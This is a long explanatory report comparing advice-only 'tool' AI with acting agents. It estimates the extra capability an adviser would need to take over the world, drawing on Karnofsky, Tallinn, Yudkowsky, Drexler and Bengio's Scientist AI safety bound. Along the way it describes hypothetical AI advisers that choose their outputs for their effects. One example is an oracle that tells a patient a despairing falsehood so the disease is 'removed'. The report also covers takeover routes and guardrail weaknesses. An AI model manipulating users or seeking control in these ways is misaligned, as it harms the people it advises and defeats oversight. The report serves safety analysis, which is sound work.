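# Tool AI, agent AI and the capability an AI would need to take over the world

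## What the question asks

A route planner such as Google Maps scores the possible routes across a city by distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one on a screen. Nothing in the city changes if nobody reads the screen. A self-driving car can make the same calculation, but it then drives the route itself, whether or not anyone is looking.

Writers on AI safety call systems like the planner *tool AI* and systems like the car *agents*. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the distinction in a critique reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), using the planner as his example. He had used the same example a year earlier in a conversation and email exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), remarking that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you hook the car up to it.

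Some researchers take seriously the possibility that a sufficiently capable AI could take control of the world from humanity. The question is whether an AI that can only advise people would have to be more capable to do this than one that acts for itself, and if so, how much more. If the difference is large, developers could build considerably more capable systems and keep the danger down by restricting them to advice, but if it is small, that restriction would add little protection. Nobody appears to have published an estimate, partly because the question is hard to state precisely.

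### Takeover, threshold and gap

*Takeover* means an AI gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the word for cases where AI systems themselves seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. That excludes people using AI to seize power over everyone else, as well as a world that AI has made too complex for people to steer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes active loss of control from the passive kind, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions.

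Bales then distinguishes three things that an AI with great power might do to people. It might dominate them by exercising illegitimate power over what they do, incapacitate them by destroying their ability to build decent lives, or disenfranchise humanity by removing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Takeover in the sense above is closest to disenfranchisement. Which outcome is meant affects how capable the AI has to be, because Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme amounts of power.

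Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong and which no manager will risk their job by going against. Sotala classes this as "confined but effectively in control". Humans still sign every order, so it is unclear whether they have lost power. Bales considers a similar case, in which an AI steers civilisation indirectly by shaping what people believe and prefer. He does not count it as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. For the comparison between advisers and agents, such control has to count as takeover, provided that it lasts and runs against what people would otherwise want. If it didn't count, an advice-only AI would be unable to take over by definition.

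The older literature often frames the question as one of *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for complete world domination. The lead required depends on the period. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since the winner may have to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

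An AI could hold a decisive strategic advantage and never use it, or attempt a takeover without one. Sotala describes two AI systems that could each achieve domination if they prepared for long enough. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has reason to act early even if its chance of success is low. An account limited to cases where success is assured would miss these attempts. Sotala also defines a lesser "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe.

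For that reason a threshold needs a probability attached to it. The *takeover threshold* is the least capability at which a takeover attempt would have a stated chance of success, in a stated world. Write T(advice, p) for the threshold of an AI that can only advise, at a chance of success p, and T(agent, p) for that of an AI that acts. Then

gap(p) = T(advice, p) − T(agent, p)

with everything else equal. The *gap* is the quantity that "how much more capable?" asks for.

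The gap cannot be negative, because an agent can also write messages to people and so has every option an adviser has. It may also have no finite value. If people would refuse a certain kind of advice however clever its author, no amount of capability gives an adviser a 90 per cent chance of success by that route, and T(advice, 90%) may not exist. The gap can also vary with p. A one per cent chance might need only one credulous official in the right post, while a 90 per cent chance needs a plan that survives many refusals. Anyone who gives a single number for the gap has therefore chosen a value of p, even if they don't state it.

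### What has to stay the same

"Everything else equal" covers at least four things, and casual comparisons tend to let all of them slip.

A comparison of tool AI and agent AI has to use the same model on both sides. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's affordances (the range of actions open to it), goal-directedness and intelligence. The gap concerns affordances, but comparing a chatbot with a commercial agent usually varies the other two as well, because developers may have trained the agent further on long tasks. The comparison can also become circular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "agentic capabilities", meaning planning, delegating and using a wide variety of tools, among the abilities relevant to loss of control. If an adviser scores low on this item merely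 because it has no tools, it is less capable by definition and the comparison measures nothing. The sensible course is to rate the model by what it could do with the tools, then take them away. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls capabilities and propensities "intrinsic" and factors such as the deployment context "extrinsic". In those terms, the gap is the effect of an extrinsic factor, affordances, measured in units of an intrinsic one, capability.

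The comparison should also give the tool and the agent the same number of copies. Bales expects that AI systems might eventually outnumber people, and Bengio and colleagues count the ability to run many instances in parallel among the advantages an AI would have over a human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even fairly limited systems can create difficult control problems once people deploy them at sufficient scale. An adviser that holds ten million conversations a day has ten million chances to find a receptive reader. It might look more dangerous than a single agent on one server, but the difference would come from the number of copies.

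The capability an AI would need also depends on the world's defences. In Sotala's biological example, how good an AI must be at designing weapons before it poses a major risk depends on how good the world is at stopping them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states the idea more generally with the "capability–control gap", defined as the consequential capabilities of AI systems minus society's combined capacity to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. This is different from the gap between adviser and agent, and the paper offers it as a way to organise questions, not as a universal safety threshold. Better defences raise the takeover thresholds for both adviser and agent, but not necessarily by the same amount. For example, better network security hinders an agent that breaks into computers but may do nothing about an adviser whose readers already have the passwords.

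The people who receive the advice matter most and are the hardest to hold constant. Sotala observes that whoever is authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. An adviser to that person needs far less ingenuity to do great harm than an adviser to a student with a laptop. Besides the person's position, the threshold depends on *compliance*, the chance that the person carries out a given piece of advice. An adviser needs people to carry out every step of its plan, while an agent's threshold depends on them only to the extent that its plan does.

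### Two things that "tool" runs together

Calling an AI a "tool" can imply both that it doesn't act on its own and that it doesn't seek goals. These are separate claims, because a system could seek goals without acting on its own, or act without seeking goals. LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, combines them by contrasting tool AI with an agent that has "its own action and goal-seeking behavior". Karnofsky's definition also combines them. His tool and his agent both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but the tool reports the result to a user, while the agent carries out the action. He adds that the tool has no motivations of any kind.

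In this report, a system is *goal-directed* if it selects its outputs for the effects those outputs will have. An ordinary route planner is not goal-directed in this sense. It ranks routes by what would happen if someone drove them, but its ranking doesn't depend on how displaying a route will affect the driver. Suppose that a planner had learned that drivers ignore the best route unless the alternatives look terrible, and so it overstated the traffic on the alternatives. That planner would be goal-directed because it would be choosing what to display for its effect on drivers, even though it would have no way to steer the car itself.

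Other researchers have separated the two properties for their own purposes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents on four dimensions. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) summarises these as autonomy, efficacy (the ability to interact directly with an environment), goal complexity and generality, so efficacy is listed separately from goal complexity. The computer scientist Jie Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, treats autonomous pursuit of a goal and access to an environment as distinct capabilities that often appear together in deployed systems but need not. Wang calls a system agentic if it has either one. An *agent* in the more usual sense has both, since it chooses and carries out actions itself to reach an outcome.

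| | Can only advise | Can act |
|---|---|---|
| **Not goal-directed** | A route planner on a screen | A script that emails an engineer whenever a server stops responding |
| **Goal-directed** | A corporate strategy adviser that words its answers so as to increase its own influence | An AI that runs a company's accounts, servers and staff in order to reach an outcome |

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would belong in the same cell as the route planner. They design it to explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. One of the main disputes is whether a very capable system can stay in that cell.

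An *oracle* is a question-answering AI, and in the older literature it often has goals of its own. The term mostly applies to the strategy adviser. Karnofsky complained that discussions of oracles pictured either an unfriendly AI "trapped in a box" or one with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully, whereas his tool had no goal at all. So an author who calls an oracle dangerous and another who calls a tool safe may be describing different cells of the table rather than disagreeing.

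The question of how capable an AI must be to take over the world is clearest for a goal-directed system that can only advise. An AI whose aim conflicts with human wishes might have the internet and a bank account, or it might have only a text window. In either case it would make an attempt with some chance of success, so we can ask how capable it must be to succeed. Even the adviser has some power to affect the world. Bengio and colleagues describe a person with locked-in syndrome as having zero affordances, because that person may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world at all. They note that an AI in a sealed computer can do more, because it still interacts with its operators.

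A system without goals, such as a route planner, would not try to take over the world at any level of capability, so it has no takeover threshold in the sense defined above. But we can still ask how capable it must be before somebody could seize the world with its help. Karnofsky raised this danger early, telling Tallinn that a program that only printed predictions would be "enormously dangerous" if it matched human intelligence on better hardware. He worried more about a human using it to gain control of the world than about someone connecting it to a machine with a strange goal. By Bales's definition, a human takeover of this kind would not be an AI takeover. The difference might not matter to the people who lose power, but the two dangers call for different safeguards and need separate estimates of the capability required.

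### "How much" needs a scale

Subtracting one capability from another requires a unit, and three are in common use.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs models on the same tasks and estimates each model's horizon from the results. A model with a four-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself runs. A gap on this scale is most naturally expressed as a ratio, which here is how many times longer the adviser's horizon would need to be than the agent's.

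The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The size of a point is set by convention, so a ten-point gap is meaningful only when compared with the gaps between known models.

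*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It measures an input, so two models with equal compute can differ in ability as methods improve. It is appealing because a developer can know it in advance. Bengio and colleagues expect risk to grow with the compute that goes into agents, because more dangerous plans require more compute. They also credit some of the past decade's progress to computation that models use while answering, which training compute leaves out.

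None of the three scales measures the ability to take over the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names deception, persuasion, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and intend) and the evasion of oversight among the capabilities that loss of control might involve, and reports that experts do not agree on which combination or what level would be enough. An adviser would rely on persuasion and theory of mind far more than an agent would, and a test made of software tasks gives little evidence of either. Stating the gap in hours, points or operations therefore assumes that the abilities that matter for takeover rise in step with those the scale records.

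### Four positions

Some people think the gap is large, because an adviser need not have goals and people can examine its advice before they act on it. Others think it is small, because advice that people follow changes the world much as direct action does. A third view is that the size of the gap hardly matters, because people have strong reasons to turn tools into agents and will soon do so. A fourth is that neither kind of AI has a single threshold, and so there is no single gap, because different mixtures of abilities could be enough in different circumstances.

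## The view that the gap is large: an adviser need not want anything

The main argument for a large gap is that a highly capable adviser without goals would have no takeover threshold. If developers can build one, restricting AI to advice looks like a strong safeguard. A weaker argument is that people can read advice before they act on it, which gives some protection even against an adviser that has goals. Holden Karnofsky made both arguments in 2011 and 2012. A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has since produced the most developed version of the main argument. The group designed an adviser that is meant to have no goals, and proved an upper limit on how often training would produce a dangerous one instead.

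### Karnofsky's program

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, began with a telephone call and went on arguing by email for six weeks. Their subject was the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to work out how to give a very powerful AI goals compatible with human welfare, a property it called "Friendliness". Karnofsky doubted that such an AI would need goals at all. He sketched the program he had in mind in a few lines of code. In simplified form they are:

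```
goal = interpret(user's request)
for each action in the list of possible actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    remember the action if its score is the highest so far
report(best action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. For each possible action, the program then predicts what would happen if someone took it and scores the prediction. The last line shows the user the highest-scoring action. Karnofsky pictured a display like the one in Google Maps, which would break the recommended action into steps and show what to expect at each one. Users who disliked what they saw could change the request and run the program again. He thought only the prediction function would have to do anything that people and computers could not already do in 2011.

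An agent's code could match the tool's in every line except the last, which would execute the best action instead of reporting it. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky argued that programmers can make software report a result instead of acting on it wherever the calculation is a distinct step in the code. He thought most existing software allowed this. IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its leading candidates with their scores instead. Karnofsky suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence in general works this way, because an intelligent system has to consider and score its options before it carries one out.

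Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from a program that searches for the best action but not for the best way to display it. The program may misread the request and rank a bad action first, but the user would still see an accurate report of that ranking. To manipulate the user, the program would have to compare ways of presenting the result and choose the one with the most useful effect on the reader, and its code doesn't do that. He therefore thought it a category error to say that the program wants anything.

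His reasoning depends on what the prediction function predicts. A reader who commented on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* pointed out that the function might estimate what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the program outputs that action. In the second case, each score includes the effect of showing the action to the user, so the search for the highest score becomes a search for the most effective message. The program would then be goal-directed in the sense defined earlier, even though its last line still only prints the action.

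Karnofsky also expected general AI to be a tool by default, because almost all software so far had worked like one. Tallinn summarised him as giving a probability above 99% to three claims all being true: the first general AI would be a tool of this kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn put the probability below 10% simply because so many claims had to be true together, and probably below 1% after weighing other evidence. Most of that disagreement is about what people will build and what they will do with it. Someone could agree with Tallinn about that and still think a tool would have no goals of its own as long as people left it as a tool.

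### Self-improvement, data and the prediction function

Karnofsky disagreed with many of his critics, who expected general AI to come from a program that rewrites its own code and thought that such a program would have to be an agent. He told Tallinn that computers overtook people at arithmetic almost overnight because programmers ran a procedure they understood on faster hardware, without any machine rewriting itself. Computers might overtake people at prediction in the same way. He also thought that the ability to improve one's own general intelligence would arrive late. A program that could do this unaided would probably already be able to design weapons or cure diseases on request, so people would have a powerful tool before any program could improve itself unaided. If developers did want self-improvement, they could have a tool improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop,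 which would leave them with a better tool.

Tallinn expected developers to use early versions as programmers well before then, much as they use compilers to compile compilers. Karnofsky agreed that developers would ask the program for improvements and consider its suggestions, but he did not agree that they would leave it to rewrite itself.

Developers have since taken a route that neither man described. They train large neural networks to imitate human text, then reward them for answers that people rate highly. As Karnofsky expected, this did not begin with a program rewriting its own source code. But it hasn't given programmers a prediction procedure that they understand.

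Another objection was that a program can't score its options well without collecting data, and that collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that his tool takes its dataset as fixed. If more data would help, the program lists what to collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it. They could later drop this review for kinds of collection that experience had shown to work as intended. This answer seems sound, though human review takes time.

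When Karnofsky asked which part of the program worried him, Tallinn named the prediction function. Karnofsky had defined the tool as a general intelligence, and in Tallinn's view this made prediction "a rug" with every potential problem swept under it. He proposed a test for anyone who designs a supposedly safe oracle. Suppose a user asks a really hard question, such as whether a given program will ever halt. The oracle contains powerful subsystems that work towards an answer, and may model physics better than its designers do. What guarantees that the computation has no harmful side effects, such as taking over more hardware? Karnofsky replied that prediction is a calculation on fixed inputs. People estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and he saw no reason why a computer should be different. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, had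 argued that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think.)

Tallinn's worry has more force now than in 2011. Programmers write each step of a route planner, so anyone with access to its source code can check that it contains no hidden objective. Developers find the prediction function of a large neural network by training rather than writing it, and they keep whatever network scores well. Two networks might make equally good predictions in every test even though one selects some of its answers for their effects. Replacing "execute" with "report" still takes away the system's power to act, but it doesn't show that the system chose the report without regard to its effects.

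### Services, and the place where three properties meet

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler started from how people develop and sell software. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services. Each would perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and computing power. Developing new services would be one of these tasks. Together, the services could do whatever a general intelligence could do, and none of them would need a long-term goal of its own.

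In Drexler's model, AI speeds up AI research across many tools and research teams, so rapid progress doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself. He argued that people could have very high capability without building agents with broad goals, though he did not claim that nobody would build them. This supports Karnofsky's position for a whole economy of systems rather than one program. The model leaves open what happens when somebody combines many services to pursue one large aim.

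In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sorts AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers systems with a high degree of all three the most dangerous. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A program that predicts protein shapes may outperform every human at that task and be useless for anything else. Aguirre recommends building powerful systems that lack at least one of the properties, and applying the strictest regulation to systems that combine all three.

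A general-purpose adviser has generality and intelligence but little autonomy. Aguirre's scheme turns the large-gap view into a policy, since it implies that developers can make such an adviser much more intelligent at tolerable risk if they keep its autonomy low. But "autonomy" covers both the power to act and the pursuit of goals, and removing the first does not necessarily remove the second. Whether anyone can build a highly capable system without goals is a technical question, and Bengio's group has gone furthest in trying to answer it.

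### Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a system with two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They suggested using it to help human scientists, to check the proposed actions of AI agents, and to help researchers build still more capable AI safely. They also predicted that the system would become safer with more computing power, whereas there is evidence that present systems become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. Their paper contained no equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues supply the mathematics for the system's central component, which they call the Predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

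They designed the Predictor's training to avoid two sources of unwanted goals. A network that learns to imitate human text may pick up human drives, including self-preservation. Developers then commonly reward the network for answers that human raters like, which rewards it for its effects on people.

**The target.** A Bayesian reasoner starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any evidence, and updates it on the evidence to reach a posterior. The hypotheses here are causal models, programs that specify how each fact about the world depends on others. The prior, P₀, is meant to favour models with short descriptions and gives every model some probability. Updating it on a dataset Dₙ of n records gives the posterior

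Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

which is the probability that a statement y is true, given a statement x and everything in the data. For example, y might be the statement that it rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Nobody can compute Pₙ exactly for a realistic range of statements. The Predictor, written Q, is a neural network that approximates it. Developers train Q to reduce a measure of error, J(Q), which is zero only when Q agrees with Pₙ on every query.

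Bengio and colleagues call this target honest, in a limited sense. Pₙ can be wrong if there is too little data or the prior is poor. But the prior and the data determine every answer, so an answer cannot be adjusted for the effect it would have.

The Predictor's training data would present only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements as plain facts. By default, it would record everything else as something that somebody said, with the source and date. For example, a network trained on data containing the sentence "the Earth is accelerating upwards" would learn to produce sentences like it. The Predictor's data would instead record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025, and that record is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating upwards.

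To explain why somebody made a claim, the system must consider whether the claim is true. The claim's truth is not recorded directly, so the Predictor treats it as a hidden variable and estimates its probability. Bengio and colleagues expect this to favour facts over imitation, because one fact can explain what thousands of people have said in different words and languages. A user can then ask how likely a statement is to be true, rather than how likely people are to assert it.

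A second network, the Explainer, suggests statements that might be relevant to a question. The Predictor estimates the probability of each, and the system averages over several sets of statements to reach an answer. This gives people a chain of reasoning to inspect, and training penalises chains whose probabilities are inconsistent. It also brings back Karnofsky's argument from inspection, but here the explanation has to contribute to the prediction and can't be added afterwards.

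The most distinctive requirement is that training must not favour a Predictor because of the effects its answers would have in the world. This applies to the measure of error, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. Bengio and colleagues call such training *consequence-invariant*. The Predictor can still learn about consequences, such as whether publishing a forecast would move a market. If developers later observe the effects of a released answer, they may add the observation to the dataset for a future training run, but they may not use it to adjust the present one. Taken strictly, the rule also covers business decisions, since a developer who releases several versions and keeps the one that customers like best has selected a Predictor for its effects.

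Formally, the requirement is a symmetry condition. If several futures are equally likely under the prior, given the same past, then a training process that does not favor any of them should behave the same way when their labels are swapped.

A counter that moves up or down by one at each step illustrates what this excludes. The chance of an upward move equals whatever the Predictor forecasts, within limits of 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range makes itself true. A forecaster who wanted the counter to settle at 5 could predict "up" whenever it was below 5 and "down" whenever it was above. A Predictor that treats up and down symmetrically can't do this, because it has to forecast even odds at zero. But it could keep steering the counter back to zero, since that pattern stays the same when up and down are swapped. Bengio and colleagues point out this exception. They also require the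 symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained Predictor will inevitably make some lopsided errors, and they concede that the requirement is hard to test from outside.

**The guardrail.** Ordinary code, which they call the scaffold, decides whether to release each answer. It asks the Predictor how likely some harmful event H would be if the system released the answer q, and how likely if the system stayed silent. The designers have to specify H. The scaffold then computes

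rise in risk = logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | stay silent)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If the rise reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. Suppose that releasing an answer would raise the estimated chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%. The odds roughly double, the rise is about 0.69, and a system with α set at 0.1 would say nothing.

The guardrail does choose outputs for their consequences. Bengio's group accepts this because the choice follows an explicit rule that people can audit and happens outside the Predictor. The weak point is that the Predictor assesses the danger of its own answers. If it rates a dangerous answer as safe, the guardrail lets that answer through.

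### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail, instead of deploying a system that always stays silent, would raise the log-odds of H over the whole period of use by more than A_safe, a limit the designers choose. They use the posterior Pₙ to measure how likely H is in each case.

Training involves chance, because the network starts from random settings and sees its data in random order. So there is a probability, written νₜ, of ending up with one Predictor or another after t steps. Theorem 5.26 states that

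νₜ(dangerous Predictors) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

at every step of training. To understand the right-hand side, sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their error J(Q), so that those in the same band are about equally far from the target. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins, when the settings are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous in the worst band, and training can multiply the share by at most a thousand, then the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

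The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share starts no higher than R_shell and grows by at most a factor of C_bad, so the average over all bands can't exceed R_shell times C_bad. The theorem assumes only that a finite C_bad exists for every band and step, and that training never reaches Predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start. But a finite C_bad could still be large enough to make the bound uninformative, so the argument depends on two further claims, that R_shell is tiny and that C_bad is modest.

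They argue that R_shell should be tiny because serious harm needs many errors that fit together. In their example, a Predictor vets a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each user, always in the same direction. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure as an illustration and say the theorem doesn't assume independence.

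The claim about C_bad depends on consequence-invariant training, which does not reward a Predictor for what its answers cause. Such training therefore does not directly favour dangerous ones. It could favour them only if they happened to share some feature that it does reward.

An appendix refines the bound for a single band B:

νₜ(dangerous | B) ≤ exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ)

The last term lowers the bound. Here d is roughly the number of independent ways in which Predictors with equal error can differ, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous Predictors become rarer as d grows. The other terms raise the bound. K measures how much the features visible to training reveal about where the dangerous Predictors are, K_μ measures how much the random starting point favours them, and N is the number of patterns of error that would produce the harm. The argument works if d is vast and the other quantities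 depend only on the complexity of the particular harm. It fails if the errors that matter for safety barely affect J, because dangerous Predictors might then be common among those with low error.

A simpler result does not depend on the claim about C_bad. Q approaches Pₙ as computing power increases, so if Pₙ would be safe behind the guardrail, Q eventually will be too. This does not establish whether Q is safe before then, which is why the theorem is needed.

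### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem concerns harm that comes from the Predictor itself, through errors that work together as if they served a goal. It doesn't cover people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm, the danger that worried Karnofsky most, or mistakes that result only from too little data or computing power. It also doesn't cover queries crafted to exploit the system, a rigged prior or dataset, or the interaction of several Predictors.

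Bengio and colleagues also exclude the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. A scaffold could take proposals from an untrusted agent, have the Predictor vet them and carry out those that pass. The whole system would then act in the world, although the Predictor would still only answer questions. They present this as a useful application, but the theorem does not cover its safety.

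Safety here means safety according to Pₙ, so a hazard for which the data contain no evidence will not count against any Predictor. The guardrail also checks answers one at a time, but harm can build up across them. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05, each would fall below a threshold of 0.1, but together they could add 5 to the log-odds and multiply the odds by about 150. Bengio's group therefore has to assume separately that a perfectly honest Predictor would stay within A_safe over the whole period of use.

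If the design works, more computing power would make the Predictor more capable by bringing it closer to Pₙ, and more data would make Pₙ better informed. Pₙ has no preference among outcomes, however large the dataset, so greater capability alone would bring such a system no nearer to a takeover of its own. T(advice, p) would have no finite value for any substantial p, whatever the value of T for an agent with the same knowledge.

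The result would hold for systems built this way, but not for a present-day chatbot confined to a text window. Developers train chatbots on human text and human approval, both of which Bengio's group blames for hidden goals. Taking away a chatbot's tools makes it an adviser, but it could still have goals. If it does, only the argument from inspection remains, and the strength of that argument depends on how well people can judge advice from a system that may understand the subject better than they do.

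### How far the argument has been tested

The 2026 paper only lists requirements for the step that marks claims as claims, and Bengio and colleagues say they provide no completed algorithm for it. Somebody would have to build a system that sorts an enormous body of text into facts and attributed claims, accurately enough to preserve the distinction. Outside science and mathematics, almost everything would be labelled a claim. The Predictor would then have to work out what it means for a statement about politics or history to be true, having seen hardly any directly confirmed examples. If it instead learned to estimate what well-informed people would call true, the design would bring back some of the imitation it was meant to remove.

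Bengio's group treats this as an assumption to check by experiment. Researchers could ask the Predictor about the same fact in paraphrase and in translation, and large differences between its answers would count against the assumption. They could also compare the probability it gives to a statement being true with the probability it gives to somebody asserting it, and a suspiciously small difference would count against the assumption too. Existing language models can supply only indirect evidence, because the design calls for training the Predictor from scratch on marked data. The group suggests retraining an existing model on such data as an experiment, and leaves testing the marking step to future work. The paper also doesn't test whether a Predictor could match an ordinary language model given the same data and computing power, which remains an engineering goal.

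The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare seems to me the part most open to doubt.

Ten thousand errors will almost never line up if they have separate causes, but they may easily do so if they share one. If a network developed an internal process that selects answers to serve some aim, which researchers call an inner optimiser, that process could produce all the errors together. Multiplying small probabilities would be of little use in estimating how often such a process arises.

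Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever causes the errors, the harmful pattern is rare among Predictors with equal error, and training never rewards it. The point about reward is a good one and marks a real difference from how developers train chatbots. Their claim about rarity is less secure, because a randomly initialised network does not produce every pattern of error with equal probability. The term K_μ in the refined bound allows for this, but Bengio and colleagues support a low value for it with an argument about cautious starting settings rather than a measurement.

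R_shell would be difficult to measure directly. It describes networks with random settings, and the bands that matter most contain very accurate Predictors, which random settings almost never produce. Bengio's group proposes checking indirectly by training many Predictors from independent starting points, then searching among those with similar error for ones that would cause harm. Finding many would refute the claim that harmful Predictors are rare, but finding none would not confirm it, since a search can miss a Predictor whose errors appear only in situations where they do damage.

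## The view that the gap is small: advice that people follow is a form of action

People who think the gap is small start from cases like an engineer who builds whatever bridge a program designs. The program determines the shape of the bridge as much as if it controlled the cranes. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes a language model that answers questions as an agent whose actions are pieces of text. It adds that such a model has less control over the world than other agents and a narrower channel for acting on it, so some gap remains even on this view.

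Bengio and colleagues, who want to build an adviser without goals, accept that a question-answering system may count as an agent because its users act on its answers. They worry about this mainly when the system has goals about the world. The small-gap view is more pessimistic, holding that finding a powerful plan is the dangerous part, whoever carries it out, and that an adviser that has to decide what to tell people will need something very like a goal.

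### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out this view in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He expected an adviser and an agent to differ far less in how they work internally than in how they behave, since both need a model of the world, a way to work out what the user wants and a method of finding plans. He thought an adviser might turn out to be the best design, but its builders would have to solve most of the same problems as an agent's builders.

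Yudkowsky began with the search in Karnofsky's sketch, which scores every possible action and keeps the best. Even a route planner can't do that. Yudkowsky said he would start a route planner with A*, a method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to explore promising routes first. Faster versions of A* guarantee only that the route is no more than a known multiple of the shortest route's length, so the route the planner shows depends partly on the algorithm.

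For harder problems, the search takes ingenuity. The rules of the Rubik's Cube are known, and anyone can count the moves in a given solution. Yet by Yudkowsky's account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new programs to exploit it. An adviser that planned better than people would also have to do original research and write its own code. Its answer would depend on the user's goal, but also on the kinds of plan its methods most easily produced. All of this happens before the last line of Karnofsky's program, so changing that line from "execute" to "report" would not remove it.

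Karnofsky relied on people to look at a plan before acting on it. Yudkowsky replied that they often can't judge what they see. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing. If the player asked why, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a computed score. Or an AI adviser might recommend a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer, when nobody can verify that the protein will fold into the right shape.

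These examples don't all support him equally. A user can check a solution to the Rubik's Cube by turning the cube, however hard the solution was to find. A laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells without understanding the reasoning behind it. The only complete test of a chess move, or of a plan for running a country, is to carry it out. Inspection therefore gives a good deal of protection when answers are easy to check but little when they are hard to check, as a disguised plan for takeover would be.

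### Choosing what to report

Users might demand plans they can understand after taking enough answers on faith. The program would then need a rule for choosing among possible explanations, and Yudkowsky argued that each obvious rule fails in a different way.

He borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. An ordinary answer might name a drug that costs $2,000 and works nine times in ten. But the program could also reply that the patient will die soon, that nothing can prevent it and that this report is 99.999% reliable, because it predicts that the patient will then despair and commit suicide. That would get rid of the disease every time and for free, so the reply beats the drug on both effectiveness and price. Rewarding the program for giving people true beliefs wouldn't rule out this reply, because it comes true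 when the patient believes it.

If the designers reward good outcomes instead, the program is not rewarded for telling the truth. It would say whatever led people to act in ways it scored as good, and a convenient falsehood might do that better than a complicated fact. If they reward user satisfaction, the program could make users happy by convincing them to take drugs. Designers could exclude some of these answers by combining the rules. Yudkowsky expected every precise specification to contain some such flaw, though he did not say that any particular failure was certain.

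Bur's example does not apply to Karnofsky's tool if the tool scores plans rather than reports of them, as Karnofsky intended. In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky suggested that the program could "print" the best policy by one fixed procedure and answer questions about the policy's effects by another, with neither procedure set up to maximise anything.

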